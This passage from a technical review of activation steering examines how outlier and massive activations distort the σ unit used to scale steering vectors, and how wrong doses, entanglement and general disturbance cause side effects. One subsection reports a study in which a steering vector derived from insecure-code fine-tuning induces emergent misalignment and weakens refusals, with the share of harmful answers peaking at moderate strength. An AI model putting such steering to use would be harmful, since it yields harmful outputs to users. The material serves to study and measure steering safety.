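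In the real model, the same token also has a second massive activation, which averages −1,507. If the steering vector's components in the two coordinates have the same sign, the two activations partly cancel and σ is about 7 times too large for 20-token texts. If the signs are opposite, the effects add up and σ is about 28 times too large. Two steering vectors with components of the same size could therefore get units that differ by a factor of four.

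LLaMA2-7B also has massive activations at the first full stop or line break, so leaving out the first token may not be enough. In the short sentences that Sun and colleagues examined, the third-largest activation was 802. If the full stop has an activation that large, σ over the remaining 19 tokens would still be about 2.8, nearly six times too large. Leaving out both tokens solves the problem in this model.

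### Why one token can outweigh thousands

The example uses one model and an idealized vector, but a similar result holds in general. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) proves that a single token with a huge norm makes the activations of a text concentrate along one direction. If M is that token's squared norm and R is the sum of the squared norms of all other tokens, the dominant direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total sum of squares.

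R grows with the length of the text while M stays the same. With the numbers in the worked example, the bound is 99.7% for 20 tokens, 86% for 1,000 and 61% for 4,096. So even at 4,096 tokens, the longest text the model accepts, one token contributes more to the sum of squares than all the others together.

This theorem measures squares around zero, while σ measures them around the mean, but for a single extreme token this makes almost no difference.

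Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured how concentrated the activations were in six models on 7,500 mathematics problems. The activations became concentrated in the same layers where the norm of the first token jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. In each model, the jump occurred at the same layer for every input, and results were similar for program code and web text. They saw the same pattern on a single prompt in three models of 70 to 120 billion parameters.

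They also tested whether the first token causes the concentration by removing, in LLaMA3-8B, only what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to that token. The token's norm then stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' norms. Entropy, which is near zero when one direction dominates, stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. This is strong evidence that the dominant direction in an all-token sample comes from one token and depends little on the text's content.

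The theorem also suggests that some layers are riskier than others, because massive activations typically appear in the first fifth of the network and fade within roughly the last 15%. A σ measured over all tokens could therefore be reasonable in a very early layer, far too large a few layers later, and reasonable again near the end.

### How much variance one coordinate can hold

Outlier dimensions affect σ through the same formula, but nearly every token contributes to their variance. We can estimate their effect from the share of the total variance that one coordinate holds. For a random direction, vᵢ² averages 1/d and the products of different components average zero, so σ² averages the total variance divided by d. If one coordinate holds a share s of the variance, it therefore raises the root-mean-square σ by a factor of

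1/√(1 − s)

Three of the shares below appeared earlier and come from *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Orion Reblitz-Richardson's audit of measurements that had gone wrong in research on refusal and moral judgement. The GPT-2 figure comes from *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026), a study of sentence comparisons.

| Model | Variance in the largest coordinate | Average effect on σ |
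|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 1.56 times |
| GPT-2 | 41% | 1.30 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 1.21 times |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.4% | 1.01 times |

These average effects are small compared with a factor of 17, but the effect varies widely between directions. If the outlier coordinate in Qwen2.5-7B, coordinate 458, varies independently of the others, it multiplies σ by less than 1.3 for half of all random directions and by more than 2.5 for one in twenty, depending on the direction's component in that coordinate.

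The factors for Qwen and Llama are also probably too low. Reblitz-Richardson reports the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions share the variance. It is the square of the sum of the variances along the principal axes, divided by the sum of their squares. It equals 1 if one axis holds all the variance and d if all d axes hold equal amounts. In the audit's test of moral directions, it was 43 in OLMo-3, 1.5 in Llama and 1.0 in Qwen.

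The largest axis holds a share of the variance equal to at least one divided by the participation ratio. Allowing for rounding, that is at least 65% in Llama and 95% in Qwen, more than the largest single coordinate holds. So the dominant axis probably combines several coordinates, as it would in LLaMA2-7B, where two coordinates have massive activations at the same token. The average σ would be about 1.7 times as large in Llama, and at least 4.5 times as large in Qwen, as in a sample missing the whole axis.

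### Learned directions can be more exposed

Steering vectors aren't random directions. A steering vector computed as a difference in means can have a large component along an outlier coordinate if that coordinate's average differs between the two groups of examples, even by a small fraction of its size.

In Qwen, Reblitz-Richardson computed difference-in-means directions for ethics and morality from different data. The absolute cosine between them was 0.90, which the audit attributes to the outlier coordinate they share. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) proves, for image models, that the cosine between two vectors approaches 1 as the same coordinate grows in both, whatever the other coordinates contain. Some of the overlap between the Qwen directions may be genuine, since ethics and morality are closely related.

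If the outlier coordinate accounts for all of the overlap and is about equally large in both vectors, its component in each is about 0.95, because 0.95² is about 0.90. A typical component in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 3,584 coordinates, is about 0.017. With the 59% share, and assuming that the other coordinates vary equally and independently, the formula gives a standard deviation along such a direction about 68 times what the other coordinates alone would give for a direction of the same length.

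In that case, the direction is a problem as well as the unit. About 90% of the push would go into the outlier coordinate, so a smaller σ would make the push safer but wouldn't make it represent ethics any better. A user can detect this by checking the vector's largest component before computing any unit. In a vector of length 1, a component of 0.95 is easy to spot.

### The same model can look clean or distorted

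Whether Llama seems to have an outlier problem depends on the tokens sampled. These measurements come from Llama 3 or 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters:

| Tokens in the sample | How concentrated the activations are | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens, including the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token | Nearly everything along one direction | Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues |
| Content tokens in the test of moral directions | 32% of variance in one coordinate; participation ratio 1.5 | Reblitz-Richardson |
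| Nouns, verbs and adjectives | Hundreds of principal components needed to explain most of the variance | Li and Subramani |
| Last content token of chat prompts | Participation ratio 97.3 | Reblitz-Richardson |
| Control token just before the answer | Participation ratio 10.2; no coordinate above 5% of variance | Reblitz-Richardson |

The control token in the last row marks the end of the prompt or the start of the assistant's turn. Reblitz-Richardson calls it the decision token because refusal directions are usually measured there. Llama's outlier distorted other measurements but not these. Standardizing the coordinates barely changed the reference value for random directions at this token, from 0.148 to 0.114.

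With a participation ratio of 10.2, a few directions still hold most of the variance at the decision token. σ can therefore differ a lot between steering directions, but no single extreme coordinate causes the difference.

The audit's figures suggest that the outlier is a property of only some content tokens, not of content tokens in general as the audit concludes. In Qwen, the participation ratio at the last content token of chat prompts was 42.4, so no direction or single coordinate can hold more than about 15% of the variance there. The 59% figure therefore can't apply to those tokens.

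The sample with the 59% share may have included sink tokens. A chat template would put its own tokens first, but without one, the sink in Qwen2.5 would be the first word of the text, and averaging over all the words would include its massive activation. This is only a possible explanation, because the two samples may also come from different layers. But it fits Li and Subramani's finding that one or two principal components explained 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia, in a sample that could include first words.

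If this explanation is right, the 59% and 32% measured for the two models depend partly on which tokens were sampled. Someone who samples other tokens would need to measure the share again instead of copying it from the audit.

### The audit's repair

Reblitz-Richardson's main fix is to standardize each coordinate by dividing it by its standard deviation. The user computes the standard deviations from activations on tokens in the same format and position as those under study, excluding sink tokens, and then recomputes all directions in the new coordinates.

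| Model | Participation ratio before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 43 | 94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 39 |

OLMo-3 served as a control. It had no dominant coordinate, so the repair should not have changed the conclusions about it, and it didn't.

The audit used standardization to compare directions, not to steer, so a user has to decide how to apply it to steering. One option is to compute both the direction and σ in standardized coordinates, then convert the push back by multiplying each coordinate by that coordinate's standard deviation. This restores the original direction of the difference in means, so only the length of the push changes. For the Qwen-like vector described above, with 90% of its squared length in the outlier coordinate, the push would shrink to about a twentieth of its former length but still go mostly into that coordinate.

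The other option is to steer along the standardized direction without converting it back. This nearly removes the outlier coordinate from the vector, so a user would have to test whether the new vector still has the intended effect.

Reblitz-Richardson also tried removing every coordinate that held more than 5% of the variance. This and standardization led to opposite conclusions about whether the refusal direction lies within the moral directions more than control directions do. After standardization, refusal scored 0.20 and the controls 0.10. After removal, refusal scored 0.21 and the controls 0.45 to 0.55. When the two corrections disagree like this, the audit recommends changing the format or position of the sampled tokens, because no correction can be trusted on such data. Standardization can also flatten differences in variance that the model uses.

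The evidence for the repair comes from only one research programme, and the failure the repair corrects appeared in only two models. Nobody appears to have tested whether steering works better with σ computed after such a repair than before it.

### Which calibration samples make σ unsafe

The risk of distortion is highest when σ is measured over every token of many short texts at a middle layer. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) measured its steering scale as the average norm over every position in six prompts, including the chat template tokens. The average was about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. Extreme tokens can inflate the average norm as well as σ, so a few template tokens, rather than the text the user wants to steer, could account for some of the 45-fold gap between Qwen and Llama.

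Leaving out the first position works for some models but is useless for others. According to *House of Cards*, Mistral-7B has its massive activations at the first full stop, not at the first token. Adding a BOS token at the start moves them to that token, while placing one after the full stop produces massive activations at both. A filter that works with one tokenizer setting can therefore miss the extreme token with another. It's safer to leave out every token whose norm is more than, say, ten times the median, wherever it occurs.

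Averaging the activations over each text before computing σ doesn't solve the problem if the texts differ in length, for the same reason that this averaging can distort a difference in means. In the LLaMA2-7B example, σ is about seven times too large if half the texts have 10 tokens and half have 20. The MAD can't correct this, because every text's average contains the error.

Sampling only the last token usually avoids massive activations, but in LLaMA2-7B the last token may be the first full stop, which can carry one. If half the texts are single sentences ending in a full stop and the other half contain no full stop, half the sampled values are extreme. With a value of 802 at the full stop, σ would be more than 12 times too large, and using the MAD instead would not prevent the distortion.

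Some models may have no tokens free of massive activations to sample. Fahradyan and colleagues report massive activations at every token in the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and Pythia families, with larger values in larger models. These values don't affect σ if they are constant, however large they are, but even modest variation does. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest massive activation has a standard deviation of 141 across texts. If a coordinate varied that much at every token, it would raise σ in the worked example from 0.5 to about 2.3 whichever tokens were sampled, and the MAD would rise by about as much.

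A user can check for the simpler problem with very little computation. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* found that, once massive activations appear, the first token's activation points in almost the same direction for every input. One prompt is therefore enough to measure how far the sink token's projection lies from the others. If the distance is k ordinary standard deviations and sink tokens make up a share ε of the sample, σ is too large by a factor of

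√(1 + k² · ε(1 − ε))

The error stays below 10% only if k is at most about 2 for 20-token texts, or 14 for 1,000-token texts. In the LLaMA2-7B example, k was 80.

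## Does a wrong dose cause off-target behaviour?

If outliers make σ 17 times too large, as in the LLaMA2-7B example with short texts, a nominal push of 2σ moves the activation by about 35 ordinary standard deviations. A push that large may well cause off-target effects, which are changes in behaviour or ability that the steering was not meant to produce, such as worse arithmetic in a model steered to be polite. Doses that are too large do cause such effects, but some also occur at doses that leave the text fluent, and a better unit wouldn't prevent those.

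### Three causes of off-target effects

An overdose is too large a push along a direction that works well at a lower strength. In the earlier example with three possible next words, increasing α from 2 to 5 raised the probability of "happy" to 98%, so the model would repeat one word instead of writing joyfully. Entanglement means that the direction itself affects several behaviours, so any dose that changes one also changes the others. General disturbance is the harm from moving an activation far in any direction, even a random one.

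If outliers distort the unit used to set a steering vector's strength, only the vector's length changes. The wrong length can make the steering too strong, disturb the model's behaviour generally, or magnify the side effects of an entangled direction, but it can't make a clean direction entangled. Lowering the strength is enough to fix an overdose, while entanglement requires a different direction.

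Reversing the steering vector helps to tell the causes apart. For small α, the change in an off-target score is roughly

change = aα + bα²

Reversing the vector changes the sign of the first term but not the second. Suppose a mathematics score falls by 6 points with the vector and rises by 2 with its reverse. Half the difference, (−6 − 2)/2 = −4, is the part that reverses, and it suggests entanglement. Half the sum, (−6 + 2)/2 = −2, is the part that doesn't reverse, which could come from general disturbance or from a curved response specific to this direction. Comparing the result with random vectors that disturb the model equally can help tell these two causes apart.

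| Test | Overdose | Entanglement | General disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the dose | Side effect mostly disappears, intended effect mostly remains | Both shrink by about half | Side effect shrinks to about a quarter |
| Reverse the vector | No fixed pattern | Side effect reverses | Side effect stays about the same |
| Use random vectors that disturb the model equally | Side effect is smaller | Side effect mostly disappears | Side effect stays about the same |

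These are idealized patterns, and one vector can show all three at once.

### Stronger steering and worse text

In sweeps over the coefficient, text gets worse as steering gets stronger. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from talking like a pirate to personality traits, with coefficients from 1 to 20. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100. The trait score rose at low coefficients and then fell, while coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout and approached zero at the highest coefficients. The best strength depended on the behaviour. Scores for personality traits peaked lower than those for personas and fell at lower coefficients, while a few formatting habits improved with stronger steering.

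Over all trials, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with a written instruction. This probably exaggerates how much well-tuned steering reduces coherence, because the steering average seems to include coefficients that nobody would choose.

Bas and Novak found that, for a vegan persona, the model tolerated higher coefficients when the vector was computed from more examples. They attribute this to the vectors being more stable, but part of the effect may come from measuring strength by the coefficient. They also report that the difference between the two groups of examples shrank as the number of examples grew. Since the coefficient multiplies that difference, a coefficient of 10 would add a shorter vector when more examples were used, which the model would tolerate more easily.

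*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* varied both the layer and the coefficient in Llama-3.3-70B. A system prompt told the model to be dishonest or dismissive, and steering was meant to restore honesty or compassion. With a fixed coefficient, measured in units of the gap between classes, honesty peaked around layer 26 and compassion at layer 29. Just past layer 30, high coefficients made the compassionate answers much less coherent. Small changes in layer or coefficient could sharply reduce performance.

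Coherent text was weak evidence that a dose was harmless. The researchers looked for settings that kept at least 90% of the normal coherence, but steering with a fixed coefficient still lowered scores on MMLU and two tests of general helpfulness. At higher coefficients, those scores collapsed. Answers also became less coherent over ten turns of compassion steering, and the model repeated itself more than with the other methods.

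Rules that steer only the tokens on the wrong side of a boundary generally did less damage. The exception was honesty steering in Llama, where activations from neutral text fell near or below the boundary. A rule that moves tokens on the wrong side to a fixed target therefore changed neutral text too, and general ability suffered. This suggests that damage depends on how much of the text a method changes as well as how strongly it pushes each token. But these sweeps didn't include random vectors for comparison, so they can't distinguish the effects of an overdose from those of disturbing the activations in general.

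### Side effects compared across methods

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of side effects in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, testing 23 methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models. A judge scored how clearly each answer expressed one of 500 concepts, from 0 to 2. The team also measured eleven possible side effects, covering fluency, relevance, instruction following, knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, truthfulness, social bias and safety. They expressed each loss as a share of the measure's full range and averaged the eleven results.

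For methods with an adjustable strength, this average generally rose with the intended effect. The following results are for English prompts in the smaller model, with each method at the strength that best balanced concept, relevance and fluency. All three measures run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
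| Heyman and Vandeputte's token-by-token strengths, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Vector learned from preferences between answers | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Vector trained to make example answers more likely | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The difference-in-means method had about a quarter of the token-by-token method's effect but lost nearly four times as much fluency. Side effects therefore depend on the method as well as on how strongly the output expresses the concept. Some loss of relevance is unavoidable in this task, because an answer that brings in an unrelated concept strays from the question.

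No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than the written prompt while also having a smaller average side effect. This result didn't depend much on weighting the eleven measures equally. When Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, it held in more than 99.8% of them. When the weights were concentrated on a few measures, it held in 89% of draws for the smaller model and 92% for the larger.

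Steering can still be useful despite this result. The token-by-token method expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt did, though with greater drawbacks, and a prompt has no numerical setting for strength. Each point in the comparison used one coefficient for all concepts. Tuning the coefficient for each concept might have helped the activation methods, especially if the best coefficient varies between concepts as much as Bas and Novak found.

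### Entangled directions

Many side effects appear at doses too small to damage the text. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied 67 behaviours. They had working steering vectors for 52 of them in Gemma-3-4B, 52 in Gemma-3-12B and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B, and they measured how each vector affected all 67.

For each vector, they first found the widest range of coefficients over which the text didn't become too repetitive and its perplexity under the unsteered model rose by at most 20%. They then steered at five evenly spaced coefficients within that range, generating four answers to each of 96 prompts at each coefficient. A judge model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always from 1 to 4. They measured each side effect as the slope of the score against the coefficient, multiplied by the width of the range.

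This design isolates entanglement well. The ranges extend equally far in both directions, so harm that is the same for a vector and its reverse cancels out of the slope, leaving the reversible part, the aα in the formula above.

Steering had a significant effect in 33% to 50% of the pairs of behaviours, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the strongest exceeded one point. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards recognizing harmful intent changed only 9.

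A single axis, from elaborate to terse answers, accounted for about 64% of this variance in each model. For example, a vector for initiative also made the model give more examples. Such changes aren't always harmful, since a user who wants initiative may welcome examples. Response length alone explained at most 19% of the variation, so differences in length don't fully explain the effects.

Entanglement can be asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The cosine between two steering vectors can't capture this asymmetry because it is symmetric, and even its best variant explained at most 23% of the variance. A low cosine with a safety-related direction is therefore poor evidence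 that a vector is safe.

Ong and colleagues did better with a method that predicts side effects without steering the model. It estimates how a steering vector will change by the time it reaches a later layer, then compares the result with classifiers for each behaviour. Among the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time. The scores are less certain because they depend on a judge model. One human rater's rankings met the team's standard for agreement with the judge on only 4 of the 15 behaviours checked.

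*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) steered four models with 300 sparse autoencoder features each, always at a coefficient of 1. For each feature, Duan counted how many features in a later layer changed noticeably, relative to the total effect on the token scores. The results differed between features, and the coefficient can't explain why because it was always the same. Properties known before steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to others, partly predicted the differences, but the best predictor varied from model to model. The study also measured changes in internal features, not in behaviour.

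Overlap between directions may explain why crowded ones have more side effects. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4, a push of length 10 along one also moves the activation by 4 along the other. COAST is designed to reduce this spillover by controlling where the steered activation ends up.

Crowding can also make a feature seem easier to steer. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to make models decline unsafe requests more often. In the middle of Gemma-2-9B, features with many close neighbours tended to need smaller coefficients (rank correlation −0.55), apparently because the neighbours pushed towards the same behaviour. A small effective dose therefore doesn't show that a direction is clean. Khan and colleagues didn't measure off-target effects, so we don't know whether the crowded features also had more of them.

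Entanglement can even improve an off-target score. Yang and colleagues found that some weak interventions improved off-target scores. When they reversed the vectors and repeated just the MMLU test on the smaller Gemma-2 model, the gains vanished or became losses. Under pure entanglement, reversing a vector would turn a gain into an equal loss. A gain that only vanishes is more ambiguous, because by the formula above just half of it was reversible.

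### How much harm any large push does

The evidence on whether steering disturbs a model regardless of the vector's direction depends on what researchers measure. In La Cava and Tagarelli's experiment, random vectors lowered benchmark scores about as much as real steering vectors of the same length. In Ong and colleagues' small control test, random directions changed the scores for the judged behaviours by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the calibrated coefficient.

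These results are compatible. Answering a benchmark question requires many parts of the computation to work together, so a push in almost any direction can interfere. Making an answer more thorough or more empathetic requires a push in a particular direction, which a random vector rarely provides. In Raj's study, η was closely linked to lost language-modelling quality, which fits this account because η measures the length of the push but not its direction.

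Yang and colleagues' data provide weaker evidence. A method that disturbs the model generally should do badly on many measures at once. In the 9-billion-parameter model, methods ranked similarly on most side effects, with wrongly refused harmless requests as the main exception. The rankings agreed less consistently in the smaller model, which the team suggests may have scored too low on some tests to show further losses.

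If this account is right, correcting an inflated unit would mainly protect the model's general ability. A steering direction entangled with the tone or length of answers would still change them at the corrected dose, but by less.

### One coefficient grid at two layers

One of Khan and colleagues' own results is the closest thing to a published unit error. They tested 100 features at each of several layers in Gemma-2-2B, using the same coefficients, from 0.25 to 20, at every layer. For each feature, they looked for the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. At layer 22, 73 of the 100 features reached this threshold. At layer 24, so much of the text was degenerate that they left the layer out of their main analysis.

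They report an activation scale of about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. They conclude that the same coefficients steered about 2.5 times as strongly at layer 24, and that this made the text collapse. But they didn't test this explanation, for example by dividing the coefficients by 2.5 and trying again.

Their formula also casts doubt on it, because it adds α times the feature's direction with no factor for the activation scale. If the direction has length 1, an α of 20 equals about 27% of the activation norm at layer 22 and 11% at layer 24. If their code multiplies α by the scale, the added vector is 2.5 times as long at layer 24 but the same size relative to the activation. Either way, η was not higher at layer 24, where the text collapsed.

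Either the absolute length of the push matters more here than η, or something else about layer 24 caused the collapse. Layer 24 is 92% of the way through the model, so the cause could be that few layers remain to correct a bad push. Khan and colleagues are right that a coefficient grid needs calibrating for each layer, but their result doesn't show that dividing by the norm is the right way to do it.

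### Broad misalignment at moderate strengths

A more serious side effect appeared only within a limited range of strengths. Training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked whether steering could have the same effect.

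They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts. They used the average difference in activations as a steering vector and added it to the original model. They then gave the steered model harmful requests and counted the answers that were harmful and scored above 50 out of 100 for coherence.

| α | Harmful and coherent answers | Average coherence |
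|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32% | 94.05 |
| 2.5 | 37.38% | not given |
| 3 | 12.78% | not given |
| 5 | 0% | 4.30 |

Only 4 of the 313 answers at α = 5 were coherent enough to count, so the zero there doesn't mean that the model had become safe again.

The direction seems to entangle insecure coding with a broader tendency to cause harm. General disturbance is unlikely to explain the peak, because vectors from fine-tuning on secure code had no comparable effect. The loss of coherence at higher strengths looks like an overdose. Part of the peak reflects weaker refusals, because the test prompts are harmful requests. Other steering studies also report this side effect.

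If someone applied Cao and colleagues' vector using a unit that was 2.5 times too large, a nominal strength of 1 would produce the results for 2.5, and about 37% of answers would be harmful instead of 0.3%. This example is hypothetical, because Cao and colleagues multiplied a raw difference in means and did not use σ. The error in the LLaMA2-7B example was of similar size, with one extreme token in a 1,000-token text making σ 2.7 times too large.

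### Doses that are too weak

If the dose is too small, a researcher can wrongly conclude that a direction does nothing. Someone who tested Cao and colleagues' vector only at α = 1 would have called it harmless.

Khan and colleagues found the same problem at layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, where 46 of 100 features failed to reach the threshold at any positive coefficient up to 20. The model's behaviour changed substantially at a coefficient of −20, so these features weren't inert. The number of apparent failures also depended on the threshold. In another setting, 3% of features failed when the threshold was a change of 5 percentage points, and 30% failed when it was 20 points.

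Too strong a dose can also look like no effect. Khan and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". Degenerate text contains no such phrases, so the search counted it as not a refusal. At a coefficient of 20, the search agreed with an independent judge only half the time. Khan and colleagues filtered out degenerate answers, but researchers who don't could mistake a very strong dose for a useless vector.

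Ong and colleagues found no usable range of coefficients for steering Gemma-3-12B towards verifying claims, although steering towards the same behaviour worked in the other two models. They attribute the failure to how the dose was calibrated in Gemma-3-12B, not to the behaviour itself.

Correcting a distorted unit can cause an underdose. Suppose a study chose 2σ by trial and error, using a σ that sink tokens had made 17 times too large. A user who leaves out the sink tokens and applies the same 2σ gets a push only 1/17 as long as the one that worked. The vector might then appear to have no effect.

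A negative result is more convincing if the tested strengths go high enough to start damaging the generated text. If the behaviour still hasn't changed at that point, the dose probably wasn't too small. The vector could still be badly computed, or the layer unsuitable.

### The missing link between outliers and harm

None of the studies discussed here shows both that outliers distorted the unit used to set steering strength and that the resulting dose caused harm. Separate experiments, often in different models, provide evidence that extreme activations inflate the unit, that an inflated unit makes the added vector longer, and that a longer vector worsens side effects.

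Tuning may explain why the full sequence is hard to find. Ong and colleagues multiply their coefficient by a factor that normalizes the size of the push across layers. If a sink token inflated that factor, they would find that smaller coefficients worked, and the pushes would end up about the same size. Other studies that tune the coefficient by its effects can correct the error in the same way.

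The harm is more likely when someone fixes the nominal dose in advance. La Cava and Tagarelli fixed it at η = 0.10 but didn't repeat the experiment with the first token excluded from the norm. Khan and colleagues used the same coefficients at every layer but didn't examine whether outliers contributed to the difference between 75 and 188. That difference could equally come from ordinary growth of the residual stream.

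## Does a dose carry over between layers, models and tasks?

An error in the unit σ does no harm if the user tunes α afresh in every setting, because the tuning compensates for it. Suppose the best added vector at some layer has length 6 and the true σ is 1. A user who measures σ correctly will settle on α = 6, while one whose σ is three times too large will settle on α = 2, so both will add the same vector.

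An error in the measured unit matters when the user reuses α in another setting without retuning it. Let e be the measured unit divided by the correct one. If the same α would work in both settings with the correct unit, the push in the new setting is e_new/e_old times what it should be.

| Error in the old setting | Error in the new setting | Push compared with the right one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times too large | 3 times too large | Right |
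| 3 times too large | None | A third as long |
| None | 3 times too large | Three times as long |

Even a large error in σ cancels if it is the same in both settings, but it can change while the model, layer and steering vector stay the same. In the LLaMA2-7B example, a user who tuned α with 20-token texts and then remeasured σ on 4,096-token texts would get a push about one-eleventh of the intended length.

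If one α sets the push in several places, as in ITI, errors in the measured σ that differ between those places cause harm even if α is never transferred. Suppose two heads both have a true σ of 1 and need a push of 5, but the second head's σ is measured as 3. With α = 5 the pushes are 5 and 15, and with α = 1.67 they are 1.67 and 5, so no α is right for both heads. Massive activations probably don't affect ITI's head outputs, but a user who steers several layers of the residual stream with one α could easily have this problem.

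All of this assumes that, with the correct unit, the same α would be right for every layer, model and task. The experiments below test that assumption for the norm, but not for σ or the MAD.

### Raw coefficients in different models

In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tried to make Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B less sycophantic with ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge. Every vector had length 1, so the coefficient set the length of the added vector. They tried coefficients up to 5,000 in Gemma but only up to 500 in Qwen, whose activations are much shorter at the steered layer. After tuning, they chose 2,000 for the three main roles in Gemma and 200 in Qwen. The tenfold rescaling was therefore about right, but neighbouring candidates differed by a factor of 2 or 2.5, so a smaller mismatch would not have shown up.

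The two models still responded differently at these matched doses. Kelkar and colleagues scored sycophancy by how much more likely the model was to give the answer that agreed with the user, on a logarithmic scale. Random vectors lowered this score by an average of 0.15 in Gemma and 0.76 in Qwen. This may be partly because Qwen agreed with the user more often to begin with, 84% of the time without steering compared with 59.7% for Gemma.

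For two further roles, Scientist and Contrarian, steering towards the role reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but steering away from it did so in Qwen. Changing the unit rescales the steering vector without reversing its direction, so no unit could make one coefficient work for these roles in both models.

The gap is wider for the sparse autoencoder features in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, where coefficients run from 8 to 14 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 200 to 1,200 in Gemma 2 9B. The paper reports that Gemma's coefficients are 75 to 100 times as large as Llama's and attributes the difference mainly to the decoder vectors, the directions that an autoencoder assigns to its features. Gemma's all have length 1, while Llama's range from 0.87 to 2.14.

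That explanation doesn't work, because the paper's steering formula first divides each decoder vector by its length, so the coefficient is the length of the push in both models. Even without this step, the decoder lengths could account for a factor of about 2 at most. If someone reused a Llama coefficient of 10 but forgot to divide, the push would be between 8.7 and 21.4 long, depending on the feature.

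Activation norms explain much more of the gap. *MoRFI* (Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas, 2026) steered base versions of the same two models at the same layers, and its figures imply average norms of about 11 in Llama and 227 in Gemma. Divided by these norms, Llama's coefficients run from 0.7 to 1.3 and Gemma's from 0.9 to 5.3. This reduces the ratio of Gemma's coefficients to Llama's from 25 to 1.2 at the low end of the ranges, and from 86 to 4.2 at the high end. The norms of the instruction-tuned versions may differ somewhat, but probably not by enough to change this conclusion.

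### An overshoot blamed on the calibration sample

Dimakopoulos and colleagues studied why models forget by fine-tuning Llama, Gemma and Mistral 7B on facts the models hadn't known. This made the models worse at recalling facts they had known. Steering a single autoencoder feature brought some of this knowledge back. The best feature raised Llama's accuracy from 17.8% to 23.8%.

Dimakopoulos and colleagues set the length of each push to α times the average activation norm, measured on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. For each feature, they searched values from 0.05 to 0.75 for the α that gave the highest accuracy. They then compared the best pushes with the displacement, the distance between the average activations of the damaged model and those of a model fine-tuned only on known facts. The best push was 1.93 to 3.86 times as long as the displacement in Llama, and up to 4.09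 times as long in Mistral.

They attribute this overshoot to the calibration sample, since activations on Alpaca may differ in scale from those on the test questions. But they tuned α, which compensates for an error in the norm, so a wrong norm can't be the main cause. It could still have affected which features were chosen, because each had to improve accuracy at a fixed α of 0.4 before tuning, and an inflated norm would have favoured features that tolerate strong steering.

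A simpler explanation is that a single feature points in a different direction from the displacement. If the cosine between them were 0.3, the push would have to be more than three times as long as the displacement to move the activation equally far in the displacement's direction. Dimakopoulos and colleagues also suggest that later layers correct imprecise pushes, which would let the model tolerate an overshoot.

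The reported displacements support using the norm as a unit. The same kind of fine-tuning moved the activations by 2.03 in Llama, 45.29 in Gemma and 1.49 in Mistral, but these distances are nearly the same fraction of each model's average norm (18%, 20% and 19%).

The best doses varied more. Among the top features in Llama, the best α ranged from 0.10 to 0.70, although the features at the low end improved accuracy so little that their best α is uncertain. A unit based on the norm can't remove this variation, because all these features share one layer and one norm.

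Doses did carry over to new questions of the same kind. With α fixed in advance, steering raised accuracy over the unsteered model by an average of 23.0% on the questions used for tuning and 21.2% on new ones.

### An audit with and without normalization

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* tests whether larger models are easier to steer, using difference-in-means vectors for concepts such as Paris in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. When the same raw coefficient was used for every model, the effect grew steadily from the smallest Qwen3 model to the 14-billion-parameter one. But the length of the steering vector varied between 12% and 27% of the activation norm, with no clear relation to model size, so the same coefficient was a different relative dose in each model.

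The researchers then expressed the dose as a fraction of the norm and used separate concepts to choose the layer and strength for each model. They also changed the score to the gain in log-probability for the target concept over a control concept, such as Tokyo. Steering now worked at every size, and the trend was no longer significant. The effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73), so a moderate trend is still possible.

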